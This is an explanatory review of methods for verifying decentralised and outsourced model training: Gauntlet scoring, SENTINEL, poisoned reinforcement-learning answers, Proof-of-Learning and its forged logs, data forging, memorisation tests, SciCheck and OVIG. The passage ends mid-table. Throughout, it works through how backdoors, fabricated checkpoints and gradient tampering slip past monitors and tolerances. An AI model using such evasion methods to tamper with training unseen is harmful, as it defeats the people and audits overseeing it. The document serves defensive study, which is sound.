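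The validator calculates a participant's combined score by multiplying μ by the long-term rating, so both need to be high. Every failed quick check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its earlier value. In the 2025 run, the average included updates from the 15 highest-scoring participants, weighted equally. Payments grew with the square of a participant's lead over the lowest score, which made one strong account more profitable than several weak ones.

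**Scaling.** Before averaging, Covenant-72B scales the pseudo-gradients relative to their median length, so that a single enormous one cannot dominate the update.

Ratings and running averages, like SafeguardSGD's totals, depend on contributors keeping the same identity. Someone with a bad record can register again, but the new account starts with μ at zero.

### Three invented contributors

Suppose that Ada trains honestly, Ben copies Ada's pseudo-gradient, and Cleo, after ten honest rounds, multiplies an honest pseudo-gradient by 100. If the validator tests all three at full length, it might measure the following:

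| Contributor | Fall in loss on assigned text | Fall in loss on random text | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.010 | 0.006 | 2 |
| Ben | 0.005 | 0.006 | 2 |
| Cleo | −0.400 | −0.410 | 200 |

Ada and Ben sent the same numbers, so they can be separated only by their results on the assigned text over time, not by the loss on random text. In this round s is 1 for Ada and −1 for Ben, but Ben's result could easily be 1 in the next round. If γ is 0.9 and Ada's result is 1 in every round, her μ reaches 0.65 after ten rounds. If Ben's results alternate between 1 and −1, his μ ends at about −0.03. With a rating of 30 each, Ada's combined score is 19.5 and Ben's is about −1, so Ben soon drops out.

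Cleo comes last in this round, but one bad result does little harm to a good record. The validator may also skip Cleo, since in the 2025 run it compared only five participants per round. Scaling limits the damage. The median length is 2, so the system shrinks Cleo's pseudo-gradient by a factor of 100, and it counts no more than Ada's. The mean length would be a poor reference because Cleo's own pseudo-gradient raises it to 68.

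In the 2025 version, the loss test could not have detected Cleo's trick, because the validator applied only the signs of the entries, and multiplying them by 100 does not change their signs. Lidin and colleagues write that badly scaled contributions often score poorly, but only the normalisation before averaging would have helped here. They acknowledge that the scoring may still miss some misbehaviour, and that a single bad contribution may take effect before the participant's score has fallen.

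### Behaviour that the sampled text never triggers

Gauntlet does not check whether a contribution is a legitimate update. Participants may use extra data or change their training settings, and the scoring rewards them if the loss falls further. Lidin and colleagues prefer scoring to replay partly because replay would reject such improvements. As a result, nobody knows exactly what went into the 2025 model, and its training data is estimated at 100 to 200 billion tokens.

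The freedom also allows backdoors. Changing the parameter v from the earlier example has no effect on the loss score, because v matters only when the trigger appears. Suppose one of 17 accepted contributors trains honestly on the assigned data and then adds a change to v equal to a tenth of the pseudo-gradient's total length. By Pythagoras, the honest part keeps 99.5% of its length, so the loss score barely changes. If the median length is 1, v moves by 0.1/17, or about 0.006, in each round and reaches 0.5 after 85 of the run's 6,200 rounds. Testing more text would help the validator only if the text happened to contain the trigger.

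The compression may also keep honest participants from undoing the change later. Weight decay shrinks v slightly on every honest machine, but participants send only the 64 largest entries in each block. The unsent remainder loses 5% per round, so it never exceeds about 0.7% of v. If that is too small to be among the 64 largest, honest participants never send the correction.

*Covenant-72B* evaluates the model only with standard benchmarks and sample answers, and does not report any test for deliberate backdoors. Lidin and colleagues say that some submissions failed the checks or were of low quality, but they do not report how many cheaters Gauntlet caught or how many honest participants it rejected.

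*Zeno* (2018) had already scored workers' gradients by their effect on the loss, but small shifts defeated it in the SafeguardSGD experiments. Scores from a small sample can therefore miss even attacks that lower accuracy.

The participants have to trust the validator. In the 2025 system, the validator with the most tokens at stake supplied the checkpoints and the list of accepted contributors. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor, the blockchain network that Gauntlet ran on. Covenant AI's founder accused Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder and a co-author of the 2025 Gauntlet paper, of asserting control over the project and suspending its token payments, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Steeves denied having the power to suspend the payments, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant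 AI exit* reports.

### Machines that hold only some layers

Most volunteers don't have access to eight B200 GPUs. Smaller machines can take part if each holds only a few of the model's layers and sends its activations (the outputs that the next layer takes as input) to another machine. But such a machine never produces a pseudo-gradient for the whole model, so a validator cannot score it the way Gauntlet does.

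Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, propose sending each sample along a random path through the machines and recording the loss at the end. A machine whose paths have unusually high losses is suspect. They demonstrated this only with simulated losses, for five layers with five machines each. Honest losses averaged 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a bad machine raised them by 10%, which can be detected quickly. At a threshold of four standard errors, detecting a machine that raised the loss by only 0.01 would take about 6,400 samples. The method would never detect a backdoor that does not affect the loss. IOTA's first release omitted this method and relied on validators that secretly repeat part of a machine's work.

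SENTINEL, which appeared in the same month as Covenant-72B, directly checks the activations and the gradients passed back through the layers. Its trusted machines measure how far these are from their running averages in four ways, including the average difference and the share of entries whose sign differs. A result is suspicious if any of these measures is far outside its recent range. SENTINEL bans a worker after five suspicious results, but 100 normal steps in a row clear one of them. Bad activations also make everything computed from them look wrong, so the trusted machine signals later ones not to count these errors against honest workers.

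Dolatabadi and colleagues report F1 scores "consistently" above 90%. F1 combines the share of flagged workers that are malicious with the share of malicious workers that the system catches, and is 100% only if both are. Their own results are less consistent than this. In the main comparison of 24 attacks on a model with 600 million parameters, 16 scored above 90%, four scored between 85% and 89%, and four scored zero. Other tests varied as well:

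| Attack | Flagged workers that were malicious | Malicious workers caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros instead of activations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixture of attacks | 84% | 92% | 88% |
| Noise added to activations, 128 workers | 85% | 92% | 88% |
| Noise added to activations, 256 workers | 100% | 26% | 41% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier, model with 1.2 billion parameters | 38% | 100% | 55% |
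| Reversed gradients | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The old activations caused many false alarms in the larger model, where most of the flagged workers were honest. SENTINEL missed workers that reversed some or all of the signs in their gradients, probably because gradients from different batches largely cancel in the running average. If the average is close to zero, a reversed gradient is about as far from it as the original.

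Across more than 75 attack setups, the attacks that escaped detection were mostly those that raised the loss least. Dolatabadi and colleagues find this reassuring, which is reasonable for attacks meant to disrupt training. Reversed gradients, for example, raised the final loss only from 3.82 to 3.89. But a good backdoor hardly raises the loss, so it could also escape detection. The researchers state that SENTINEL does not address backdoors.

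Some test conditions also favored SENTINEL. Only honest workers took part in the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps, and in the main comparison only a quarter of the malicious workers were active at once. When more than 60% of the malicious workers acted together, false alarms rose sharply.

### Shared answers in reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with the highest rewards more likely. Volunteers can share this work by sending each other answers as text, which needs far less bandwidth than exchanging pseudo-gradients. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) examines what a dishonest participant could do.

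The reward usually depends only on the format and the final answer, but training applies it equally to every token, so an answer can contain something unwanted and still earn full reward. In most experiments, one of four participants was dishonest, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. When the dishonest participant added a fixed phrase to correct solutions, the honest participants' models included it in almost every answer within 40 training steps. In other tests, these models learned to state that 2 + 2 = 5 or to import an unnecessary software library that an attacker could control. A fourth attack used correct but needlessly long answers. It more than doubled the length of the honest participants' models' answers, which would make the finished model expensive to run.

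Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. The first rejects an answer if any token is not among the shared model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. It stopped the phrase and library attacks but not the false arithmetic. The second uses another language model to judge each answer. It stopped the same two attacks, and the honest models unlearned the false arithmetic after about 50 steps. But in a separate test, the judge rejected about a quarter of the correct human-written solutions.

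Neither defence stopped the long answers. The attacker had the shared model write 80 answers to each question and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. An honest participant could have produced the same text by chance, so the answer alone doesn't show that it was selected. A length limit would help, but it would also cut off honest answers that need to be long. Blagoev and colleagues point out that exact recomputation would be a perfect check if all machines hold the same model, round their results identically and know the random seed behind each answer. The seed would also have to be fixed in advance, or the attacker could try 80 seeds and choose among the results.

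## Proof-of-Learning: replaying parts of a training log

A monitor can verify that an update came from the declared rule by recomputing it, but repeating a whole run takes as much computation as the run itself. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed reducing this work by having the trainer keep a log and the monitor replay selected parts of it. The method was intended to let the owner of a stolen model show who had trained it, and to let a customer check training done on someone else's machines.

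### What the trainer logs and the monitor replays

During training, the trainer records

- the parameters at regular intervals, for example every ten steps;
- which examples went into each batch, with a cryptographic fingerprint of the batch;
- settings such as the step size and the optimiser.

The fingerprints stop the trainer from swapping the data later. The trainer also encrypts the log so that only the monitor can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a date. This stops anyone else from copying the log and claiming to have been first.

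The monitor first checks the starting parameters, which must either look like random draws from the declared distribution or come with a log of their own. The randomness test is sensitive enough that a small image classifier failed it after an average of seven training steps.

A segment is the stretch of training between one checkpoint and the next. For every epoch (one pass through the training data), the monitor calculates how far the parameters moved in each segment and picks the few segments where they moved most. For each chosen segment, it loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps on the recorded batches, and measures the distance between its result and the next checkpoint in the log. If the distance exceeds a fixed tolerance, the monitor rejects the log.

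Jia and colleagues tested this on runs of 200 epochs with 390 steps each. A checkpoint every ten steps divides each epoch into 39 segments. Replaying five segments per epoch repeats 50 of the 390 steps, or 13% of the original computation. The monitor also needs the data for those steps. By the paper's formula, replaying even one segment per epoch would reveal more than 99% of the images to the monitor by the end of the run, which makes the protocol awkward for anyone who wants to keep their data private.

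The monitor replays the largest updates first to catch one particular fraud. A thief could train a new model briefly, then continue the log from a stolen, finished model. The log would contain thousands of genuine steps and one jump that training could not have produced. A monitor that replayed 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump. But in the experiments, the jump was much larger than any genuine update, so sorting by size exposed it immediately.

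### Why the protocol has a tolerance

Jia and colleagues repeated an entire run from the same starting parameters with the same batches. The two final models were 95.5% as far apart as unrelated models, because rounding differences from the order of additions had grown over thousands of steps. When they instead restarted from the recorded parameters at every step, the largest error was about 0.1% of the distance between unrelated models. They concluded that segments should be short and that the tolerance should lie between the error from honest replay and the distance between unrelated models.

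Jia and colleagues also tried software settings that force some operations to run in a fixed order. For one classifier, these settings reduced the difference over a whole run from 95.5% to 56.9%, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not help for a larger classifier. Jia and colleagues therefore treated some noise as practically unavoidable.

This was too pessimistic for a monitor with the same equipment as the trainer. The engineers at ByteDance who replayed steps to find defective GPUs got identical results from healthy machines with almost no overhead. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, also found no error when they fixed the order of operations and used the same software and type of GPU. Small errors remained between different types of GPU even with a fixed order, so a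 monitor whose hardware differs from the trainer's still needs a tolerance.

### The argument from cost

Jia and colleagues argued that producing a false log should take at least as much work as real training, so a thief would have no reason to try. They did not claim that a false log was impossible.

A thief has the final parameters and needs a history that leads to them. One approach is to work backwards. Given θ(t+1), the thief looks for earlier parameters θ(t) that satisfy

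θ(t) − η·g(t) = θ(t+1)

The gradient g(t) depends on the unknown θ(t), so the thief has to guess θ(t) and check the guess. Each check requires computing a gradient, which is the main computation in an ordinary training step. A step backwards therefore takes at least as much computation as a step forwards. The history must also begin with parameters that look random. In an experiment that worked backwards for 50 steps from a model trained for 50 steps, the resulting parameters failed this test.

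Jia and colleagues could not prove the claim about the computation required, so they presented it as a conjecture. The conjecture also applies just to thieves who reconstruct genuine training steps, but a false log only has to pass the monitor's check.

### False logs made of small steps

A fixed tolerance accepts any segment in which the recorded and replayed results are close together. The two results are always close if neither is far from the starting checkpoint.

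In the earlier example, the first honest step takes w from 1 to 0.9. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and a thief wants a log ending at a stolen value of 0.1. Without training anything, the thief can write down 180 steps of 0.005 each. If the data or settings declared in the log barely change w in the replay, the monitor gets about 1 for the first step, where the log has 0.995. The difference is within the tolerance, and so is the difference at every later step.

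Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, were the first to exploit this. They placed false checkpoints close together between a random start and the stolen model, and altered the training images imperceptibly so that the gradients computed on them almost vanished. By their count, a false step took 31 gradient computations and an honest step took one, so the false log had to be much shorter than the honest one to take less computation. But if it was too short, the checkpoints were too far apart and the replay errors exceeded those of honest training. The table gives the lengths that met both conditions for the basic method and a faster version.

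| Images | Steps in the honest log | Steps in the false log, basic method | Steps in the false log, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| Ten classes from ImageNet | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

At the upper end of each range, the false log took as long to produce as the honest one. If the time grows in proportion to the length, the shortest successful logs took from about 3% of the honest training time to produce on ImageNet with the faster version to 76% on CIFAR-100 with the basic method. Zhang and colleagues write that a monitor could not stop false logs by requiring a minimum number of steps. That is plausible for the ImageNet runs, but on CIFAR-10 even the longest successful log had less than a tenth as many steps as the honest one.

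Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped design the protocol, agreed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that it was broken, but found Zhang and colleagues' refutation weak. Zhang and colleagues had used segments of 100 steps and, on CIFAR-100, a tolerance equal to a tenth of the distance between unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller, the attack stopped working. They argued that the monitor, not the thief, should choose these values. The objection is fair, but the original proof-of-learning paper considered one checkpoint per epoch sufficient, which would make the segments nearly four times as long as Zhang and colleagues' segments.

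Fang and colleagues then showed that the same weakness allows false logs that take much less computation to produce, whatever the length of the segments. A thief does not need to alter any images, because the log also specifies the settings that determine how far a replayed step moves. The thief only has to write down the false checkpoints. They measure computation in forward passes, meaning single evaluations of the network. An honest training step takes about three, while a false log takes at most one per segment. With segments of 100 steps, a false log therefore takes at most 1/300 of the computation of honest training. The false logs passed even when the monitor replayed every segment.

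A tolerance that shrinks with the size of the step catches the known false logs. Fang and colleagues tested a rule that the difference between the recorded and replayed results must be smaller than both the recorded movement and the replayed one. In the example, the recorded movement is 0.005 and the replayed one is almost zero, so a difference of 0.005 is larger than the replayed movement and the log fails. An honest step that moves w by 0.1, with a rounding error of 0.0001, passes. The rule rejected the false logs of both papers and accepted honest runs with a step size 100 times smaller than usual. Nobody has proved that it stops every false log, and Fang and colleagues argue that a proof would require a better theory of how rounding errors affect training.

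Even this stricter rule allows considerable tampering by someone who really does train the model. Such a trainer could add something to v, the parameter that does not affect the training loss, just before saving a checkpoint. The log would pass as long as the addition was smaller than the honest movement in that segment. The fixed tolerance was also loose. Fang and colleagues set it to 0.8% of the distance between unrelated models. That distance was about 71 for their smaller classifier, so the tolerance was about 0.57, enough to add 0.5 to v in a single segment if rounding errors are small. The argument that forging a log takes too much compute does not apply here, because this trainer has already done the whole run.

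Later schemes, including *SciCheck* and *OVIG*, set their tolerances by first measuring how much honest runs differ.

### Segments that the monitor never replays

Choosing segments by size is a separate weakness. Jia and colleagues had already warned that someone who knew how many segments the monitor replays could put that many large, genuine movements into every epoch, and the monitor would replay only those.

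Fang and colleagues carried out this attack against a monitor that replayed the five largest weight changes in each epoch. The monitor always chose the five genuine segments and never checked the rest, which were fabricated. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the genuine segments take 50 of an epoch's 390 steps, or 13% of the computation of honest training. Writing the fabricated checkpoints adds at most another 3%, so the thief does only slightly more computation than the monitor, which replays the same 50 steps.

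Random selection would catch this log quickly, because 34 of the 39 segments in each epoch are false and a single random choice has an 87% chance of finding one. The monitor could replay some large segments and some random ones, which would also expose a stolen model joined to a new run. But false logs made of small steps pass in every segment, so no method of selection can catch them, which makes the fixed tolerance a more serious flaw than the selection method.

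One part of the original argument has not been refuted. Fang and colleagues also tried to reach a stolen model through genuine training steps, by reordering the training data or creating new data. None of these attempts succeeded with less computation than honest training, and whether any such attack could is still an open question.

### Data forging

A log with real checkpoints might still misreport the training data. The update depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. With a single parameter, two examples with gradients of 2 and 4 average 3, and so do two examples with gradients of 1 and 5. A trainer could therefore keep the real checkpoints and replace the batches in the log with others that produce nearly the same updates, which is called data forging. If it worked, a company could deny having trained on someone's medical records,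 or pretend to have removed them, without changing the model.

Suliman and colleagues trace the idea to Thudi and colleagues, who proved that forging becomes almost certain to succeed as batches grow without limit. Real batches are finite, and forging an update to a model with a million parameters means matching a million averages at once. Thudi and colleagues searched the remaining training data for suitable batches and reported small errors, but did not compare them with the rounding errors of honest replay.

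Suliman and colleagues compared forgery errors with rounding errors in four small models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters. They recomputed every training step ten times and recorded the largest rounding error, which never exceeded about one millionth in the standard 32-bit format. They then forged batches using the published methods. When they replaced every example in a batch, the forged update differed from the real one by at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error. In bfloat16, which has larger rounding errors, the factor was still about 100. A monitor with a carefully chosen tolerance would have rejected all of these forgeries.

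Replacing a single example is easier, since the rest of the batch stays the same. In bfloat16, with one example in 100 replaced, the error was sometimes no larger than rounding error. In the 32-bit format, it ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the rounding error. The error was smallest for examples the model already predicted well, because these have small gradients and contribute little to the average. Few examples are like that early in training, yet an image that recurs in every epoch has to be replaced in the early epochs too, and one failure reveals that the log was forged. Language models are often trained on a text only once, so their trainers may have to match just one update.

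The result also depends on the monitor knowing how large replay errors are for honest logs. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, replay on the same type of GPU gave errors of about 10⁻⁸. On a different type they were about 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁶ if both machines used a fixed order of operations. A monitor that set its tolerance using only its own GPU would reject honest logs from other hardware, but raising the tolerance a hundredfold would let less accurate forgeries pass.

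### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal than Proof-of-Learning. A verifier should be able to use the log to detect false claims about the data, even if the trainer is willing to put more resources into the deception than into the training. The paper combines replay with a test that needs less computation and can cover every segment.

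The test relies on the fact that a language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For any text, the monitor calculates

memory = (average loss on texts kept out of training) − (loss on this text)

and compares the checkpoints before and after the segment in which the trainer claims to have used the text. If the claim is true, memory should jump. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, memory of each segment's data was on average highest at the very next checkpoint and then faded gradually. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to a billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training, when steps are smaller.

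A memorization test exposes invented checkpoints between two real ones, because they lack the jumps in memorization that real training produces. If someone joins two different runs, the later checkpoints show no memorization of the earlier data. The monitor needs to test only about 1% of the data. Together with a check on the order of the data, this adds 1.3% to the compute used for training.

The test can also put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the trainer could have skipped. Suppose the monitor sets a threshold so that 10% of the texts kept out of training have jumps below it. Then 10% of any skipped texts should fall below it too. If only 4% of the declared texts do, the trainer can have skipped at most 4/10, or 40%, of them. A high limit is a reason to replay the segment, not proof that the trainer skipped data. In the GPT-2 experiments, the estimate distinguished complete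 segments from those with only 5% of the data missing.

To prevent data forging, Choi and colleagues have the trainer compute a fingerprint of the entire dataset and use it to generate both the starting parameters and the order of the texts. Changing a single character changes both. A trainer cannot pick or alter examples to produce a particular update, because the dataset has to be final before the parameters at that update exist. This method does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data is not known in advance.

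The memory test cannot detect undeclared additions, as Choi and colleagues showed in the same paper. They added extra text to one of a run's 18 segments, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from a collection of computer code. The test showed no difference from an honest run. The model still memorized all the declared data, and a monitor cannot test for texts it doesn't know about.

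Replaying the segment revealed the additions. The monitor knew to check it because the parameters had moved noticeably farther there than in neighbouring segments. Smaller additions might not cause such a noticeable difference. If only one of the 18 segments contains a small addition and the monitor replays three at random, it has a one in six chance of finding it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss modest additions in a few segments and cannot detect inserted backdoors or small direct changes to the parameters. Altering v, for example, would not change how well the model has memorised its training data.

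*OVIG* (2026) later tested an attack that tampers with gradients rather than adding data. The attack could change chosen predictions while barely affecting overall benchmark results, and it evaded Proof-of-Learning and the memory test in at least one setting each.

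## SciCheck and OVIG: measuring how much honest runs differ

A monitor with too wide a tolerance accepts false logs made of small steps, but too narrow a tolerance makes it reject honest runs from other hardware. Two systems from 2026, *SciCheck* and *OVIG*, set the tolerance by first measuring how much the results of honest training runs vary. The monitor then rejects any result that varies more.

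### Why two chips disagree about the same step

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so two working chips can get different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

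*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme case with standard floating-point numbers. Adding 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰ from left to right gives 0, but adding the two large numbers first gives 0.1. In another test, a program added eight numbers whose exact sum is 0 in many shuffled orders and got 102 different results.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combines the parts. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that types of GPU differ in the number and size of their computing units, so software divides the same sum differently on each. Results are more consistent on a single GPU. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got identical results, although the results changed with the batch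 size. One common operation in training language models can still vary between runs on the same GPU, because it often adds partial results in whatever order the GPU's cores finish.

These differences start in the last digits but grow over a long run, as they did in the Proof-of-Learning experiments.

### SciCheck's statistics and random replays

*SciCheck* is for research projects in which one scientist trains a model and another verifies the work. The first scientist posts a blueprint that fixes the data, architecture and settings, and then both scientists train a model under it. The two models start from different random parameters and end up far apart, so the verifier compares statistics of each training step that do not depend on individual parameters.

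Both scientists record 13 of these statistics for every batch, plus the length of the gradient in each layer. The 13 include the loss and its latest change, the lengths of the gradient and the update, the share of gradient entries that are positive, and a quantity called the effective signal. The verifier then trains a small neural network, the judge, on the statistics from their own run. The judge learns what ordinary stretches of 30 steps look like and gives every step of the submitted run an anomaly score. The threshold is the score that only 1% of steps exceeded in a held-out part of the verifier's run.

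The verifier rejects the submitted run if

- more than 30% of its steps score above the threshold;
- its average effective signal is below 40% of the verifier's;
- more than 5% of its steps nearly duplicate the step one epoch earlier, which suggests copying.

The verifier also replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each. At the end of every epoch, the scientist publishes a fingerprint of that epoch's checkpoints, so nobody can change them afterwards. For each segment, the verifier computes

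error = (distance between the replayed end and the recorded end) / (distance the replay moved from the start)

and rejects the run if any error exceeds the tolerance. The tolerance is ten times the largest error that the verifier found when replaying segments of the verifier's own run. Because of the division, the accepted difference shrinks along with the steps, as in Fang and colleagues' rule.

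### How flipped signs weaken the effective signal

The effective signal measures how far the entries of a gradient agree in sign. For a gradient with entries g₁ to gₙ, let ḡ be their average and q the average of their squares. The effective signal is

η = ḡ² / q

If all entries are equal, η is 1. If positive and negative entries cancel, it is 0.

Suppose an attacker flips the sign of each entry with probability s. Squares ignore signs, so q stays the same. An entry gᵢ keeps its value with probability 1 − s and becomes −gᵢ with probability s, so on average it becomes

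(1 − s)·gᵢ − s·gᵢ = (1 − 2s)·gᵢ

The average of all the entries therefore shrinks to about (1 − 2s)·ḡ, and since η contains the square of the average,

η after flipping ≈ (1 − 2s)²·η

For s = 0.1 the factor is 0.8², or 0.64, and for s = 0.25 it is 0.5², or 0.25. The exact average also includes the term 4s(1 − s)/n, which is negligible in a model with 100,000 parameters unless η is close to 1/n.

With a cut-off at 40% of the verifier's effective signal, a run fails the check if the signs of a quarter of its entries are flipped, but passes if only a tenth are. *SciCheck* estimates that the threshold lies between 14% and 18%, depending on the model, because honest runs score slightly below the verifier's. In the experiments, the check detected every run with 30% or 50% of the signs flipped. At 10%, it detected none in two of the three types of model and 29% in the third. The formula's predictions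 were not always close to the results. In one type of model, flipping 30% of the signs left 0.27 of the signal, compared with a predicted value of about 0.14.

The formula also assumes the attacker flips entries at random. Flipping a 3 and a −3 together leaves both ḡ and q unchanged, so an attacker who flips matching pairs would not lower the effective signal.

### Fabricated runs with genuine statistics

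The researchers carried out 2,700 training runs on models with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In the main experiment, which had 1,620 runs, dishonest scientists flipped signs, trained on false labels, or fabricated part of the run, each at severities of 10%, 30% and 50%. The results below use both the statistics and the replays. The F1 score is 1 if the verifier rejects every dishonest run and no honest one, and 0.40 if it rejects every run.

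| Model | F1 | Honest runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for particle-physics data | 0.966 | 0% |
| Classifier for photographs of cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% |
| Autoencoder, which compresses and restores images of digits | 0.976 | 0% |

The verifier rejected every run with flipped signs or false labels. All the runs it missed were fabricated. In these, the scientist trained for only part of the run, then filled in the rest with statistics copied from the last genuine epoch plus a little noise. The noise defeated the check for duplicate steps.

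The judge and two standard anomaly detectors could not reliably tell these fabricated runs from honest ones. Given a random fabricated run and a random honest one, they rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the thresholds would not help, because the two groups had practically the same scores. The judge was much better at recognising false labels, which it rated as more suspicious than honest training in at least 98% of comparisons on two of the models.

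Only replay caught the fabricated runs. For the missing segments, the scientist had submitted the last genuine checkpoint as both start and end, so the error was exactly 1, and no verifier's tolerance was above 0.84. The verifier therefore catches the fraud if at least one replayed segment is fabricated. If a share s of the segments is fabricated, a random choice misses them with probability 1 − s, and k choices all miss with probability (1 − s)ᵏ at most. The chance of catching the fraud is at least

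1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 10% of the run is fabricated and the verifier replays ten segments, the chance of replaying at least one fabricated segment is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Reaching 95% takes 29 segments. In the experiments, between 31% and 49% of such runs passed the replays, compared with a predicted 35%. One of them passed even though the verifier had replayed a partly fabricated segment. The scientist had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, and the resulting error of 0.58 was within the verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

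The replays alone did as well as the full system on two of the models and slightly better on the third, where the effective-signal check mainly added false alarms. The judge rejected almost nothing at its original threshold. A scientist who tampers with training could also submit the statistics of a separate honest run.

A single reference run can also be a poor measure of honest variation. In one control experiment, the verifier trained for as many epochs as the scientist but on less data, so it took fewer steps. The effective-signal check then rejected 8.9% of the honest physics runs, up from zero.

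*SciCheck* gives little protection against a backdoor that needs only one altered segment, because the verifier has only a 1.5% to 12% chance of replaying that segment. Even if the verifier replays it, a change to v might pass, as it could under Fang and colleagues' rule. On the photo classifier, rounding differences raised the tolerance to as much as 84% of a segment's movement.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, and nearly all of it went to the reference run and the judge. Replaying every segment of a submission would check all of it and take about as much computation as the reference run.

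### OVIG's profile of gradient differences

*OVIG* measures only the differences that arise when different hardware replays the same steps, not the statistics of independent runs. It is meant for a customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model. Before training begins, the customer publishes everything the replay needs, so the provider cannot do what Fang and colleagues' forgers did and declare a tiny step size to make a false log pass.

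The provider saves the training state at regular intervals. To check an interval, an auditor loads the state saved at its start and replays the steps, which gives a second version of the parameters at the end. The auditor then computes the gradient at both the provider's parameters and the replayed ones, using the same batch. The absolute differences between the two gradients, sorted by size, form the percentile profile. The auditor compares 23 points of this profile, including the median, the 90th percentile and the maximum, with limits from honest training, then does the same for relative differences.

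The attack on Krum worked because small differences throughout an update can add up to the same distance as one huge difference. A profile distinguishes the two cases because it includes a separate limit on the largest difference.

The researchers give two reasons for comparing gradients rather than weights. First, training often clips or scales a gradient before applying it, which can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. Second, if two sets of parameters differ by a distance r in a direction where the loss has curvature λ, their gradients differ by about r·|λ|. A small change in a high-curvature direction, where it affects the model's predictions most, is therefore easy to see in the gradients.

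To calibrate the limits, the researchers trained honestly for a short stretch, replayed it on different GPUs, and recorded the largest difference for each gradient entry. They used ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They set the limits at three times the resulting profile of differences. A short calibration is enough because differences between honest runs are largest early in training. In a test on a language model with four billion parameters, the auditor checked one block of 24.9 million weights. Sampling 200,000 of the gradient entries gave almost the same profile as using them all and cut the time per check from 7.3 seconds to 0.04.

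When the configuration stayed the same, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps, even without the safety factor of three. When the researchers reused limits across different datasets, text lengths, GPUs and sets of trained layers, this time with the safety factor, the false alarm rate averaged 0.055%. The highest rate was 1.1%, when they applied limits calibrated on mathematics problems to a dataset of general instructions.

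### Random audits and forfeited deposits

Saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of after every step divides a million-step run into 500 intervals and reduces the provider's storage from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes. After the provider has published fingerprints of all the saved states, some intervals are chosen at random, and a committee of auditors replays them and decides by majority. Replaying 5% of the intervals raises the total computation by 14.3%, not counting the one-time calibration.

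Auditing 25 of 500 intervals is a good check on a provider who wants to save computation. One who cheats in a tenth of the intervals gets caught with a probability of 93%. But a provider who tampers with a single interval gets caught only 5% of the time. *OVIG* therefore requires a deposit, which the provider forfeits along with the payment if any audited interval fails. Honest work pays better than cheating if

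(p − f)·(payment + deposit) > computation saved + (1 − p)·(other gains from cheating)

where p is the chance of catching the cheat and f is the chance that an honest provider fails the audit. Suppose that p is 5%, f is 0.5%, the payment is $1,000 and cheating saves $200. A deposit of about $3,400 is then enough. If a backdoor in the finished model is worth a million dollars to the provider, the deposit would have to be about $21 million. Deposits suit the prevention of skimped work much better than the prevention of sabotage.

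Deposits also make false alarms expensive. The researchers assume that f is 0.5% for a whole audit. At the highest measured false alarm rate, 1.1% per interval, an honest provider would fail 24% of 25-interval audits if the alarms were independent. A customer would be wise to recalibrate for each new dataset.

### An attack limited to the accepted range

The researchers first tested four simple kinds of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing with lower precision than agreed, and slightly altering the inputs. *OVIG* detected all four in every audited interval. With a check after every step, the gradient differences averaged between 700 and two million times the limits.

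A harder test used the gradient attack that had evaded Proof-of-Learning and the memory test, with an attacker who knew the limits exactly. The attacker chose 100 inputs on which the model was nearly undecided and tried to change its answers. At each of 100 steps, the attacker added as much of a gradient towards the wrong answers as the check would accept. The attack changed none of the chosen answers when the limits were enforced, compared with 86% in the language model and all of them in two smaller models when there was no check.

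For comparison, the researchers calibrated Proof-of-Learning's limit on the distance between weights in the same way. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Steps between saved states | Weight distance, language model | Weight distance, text classifier | Weight distance, image classifier | Gradient profile, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
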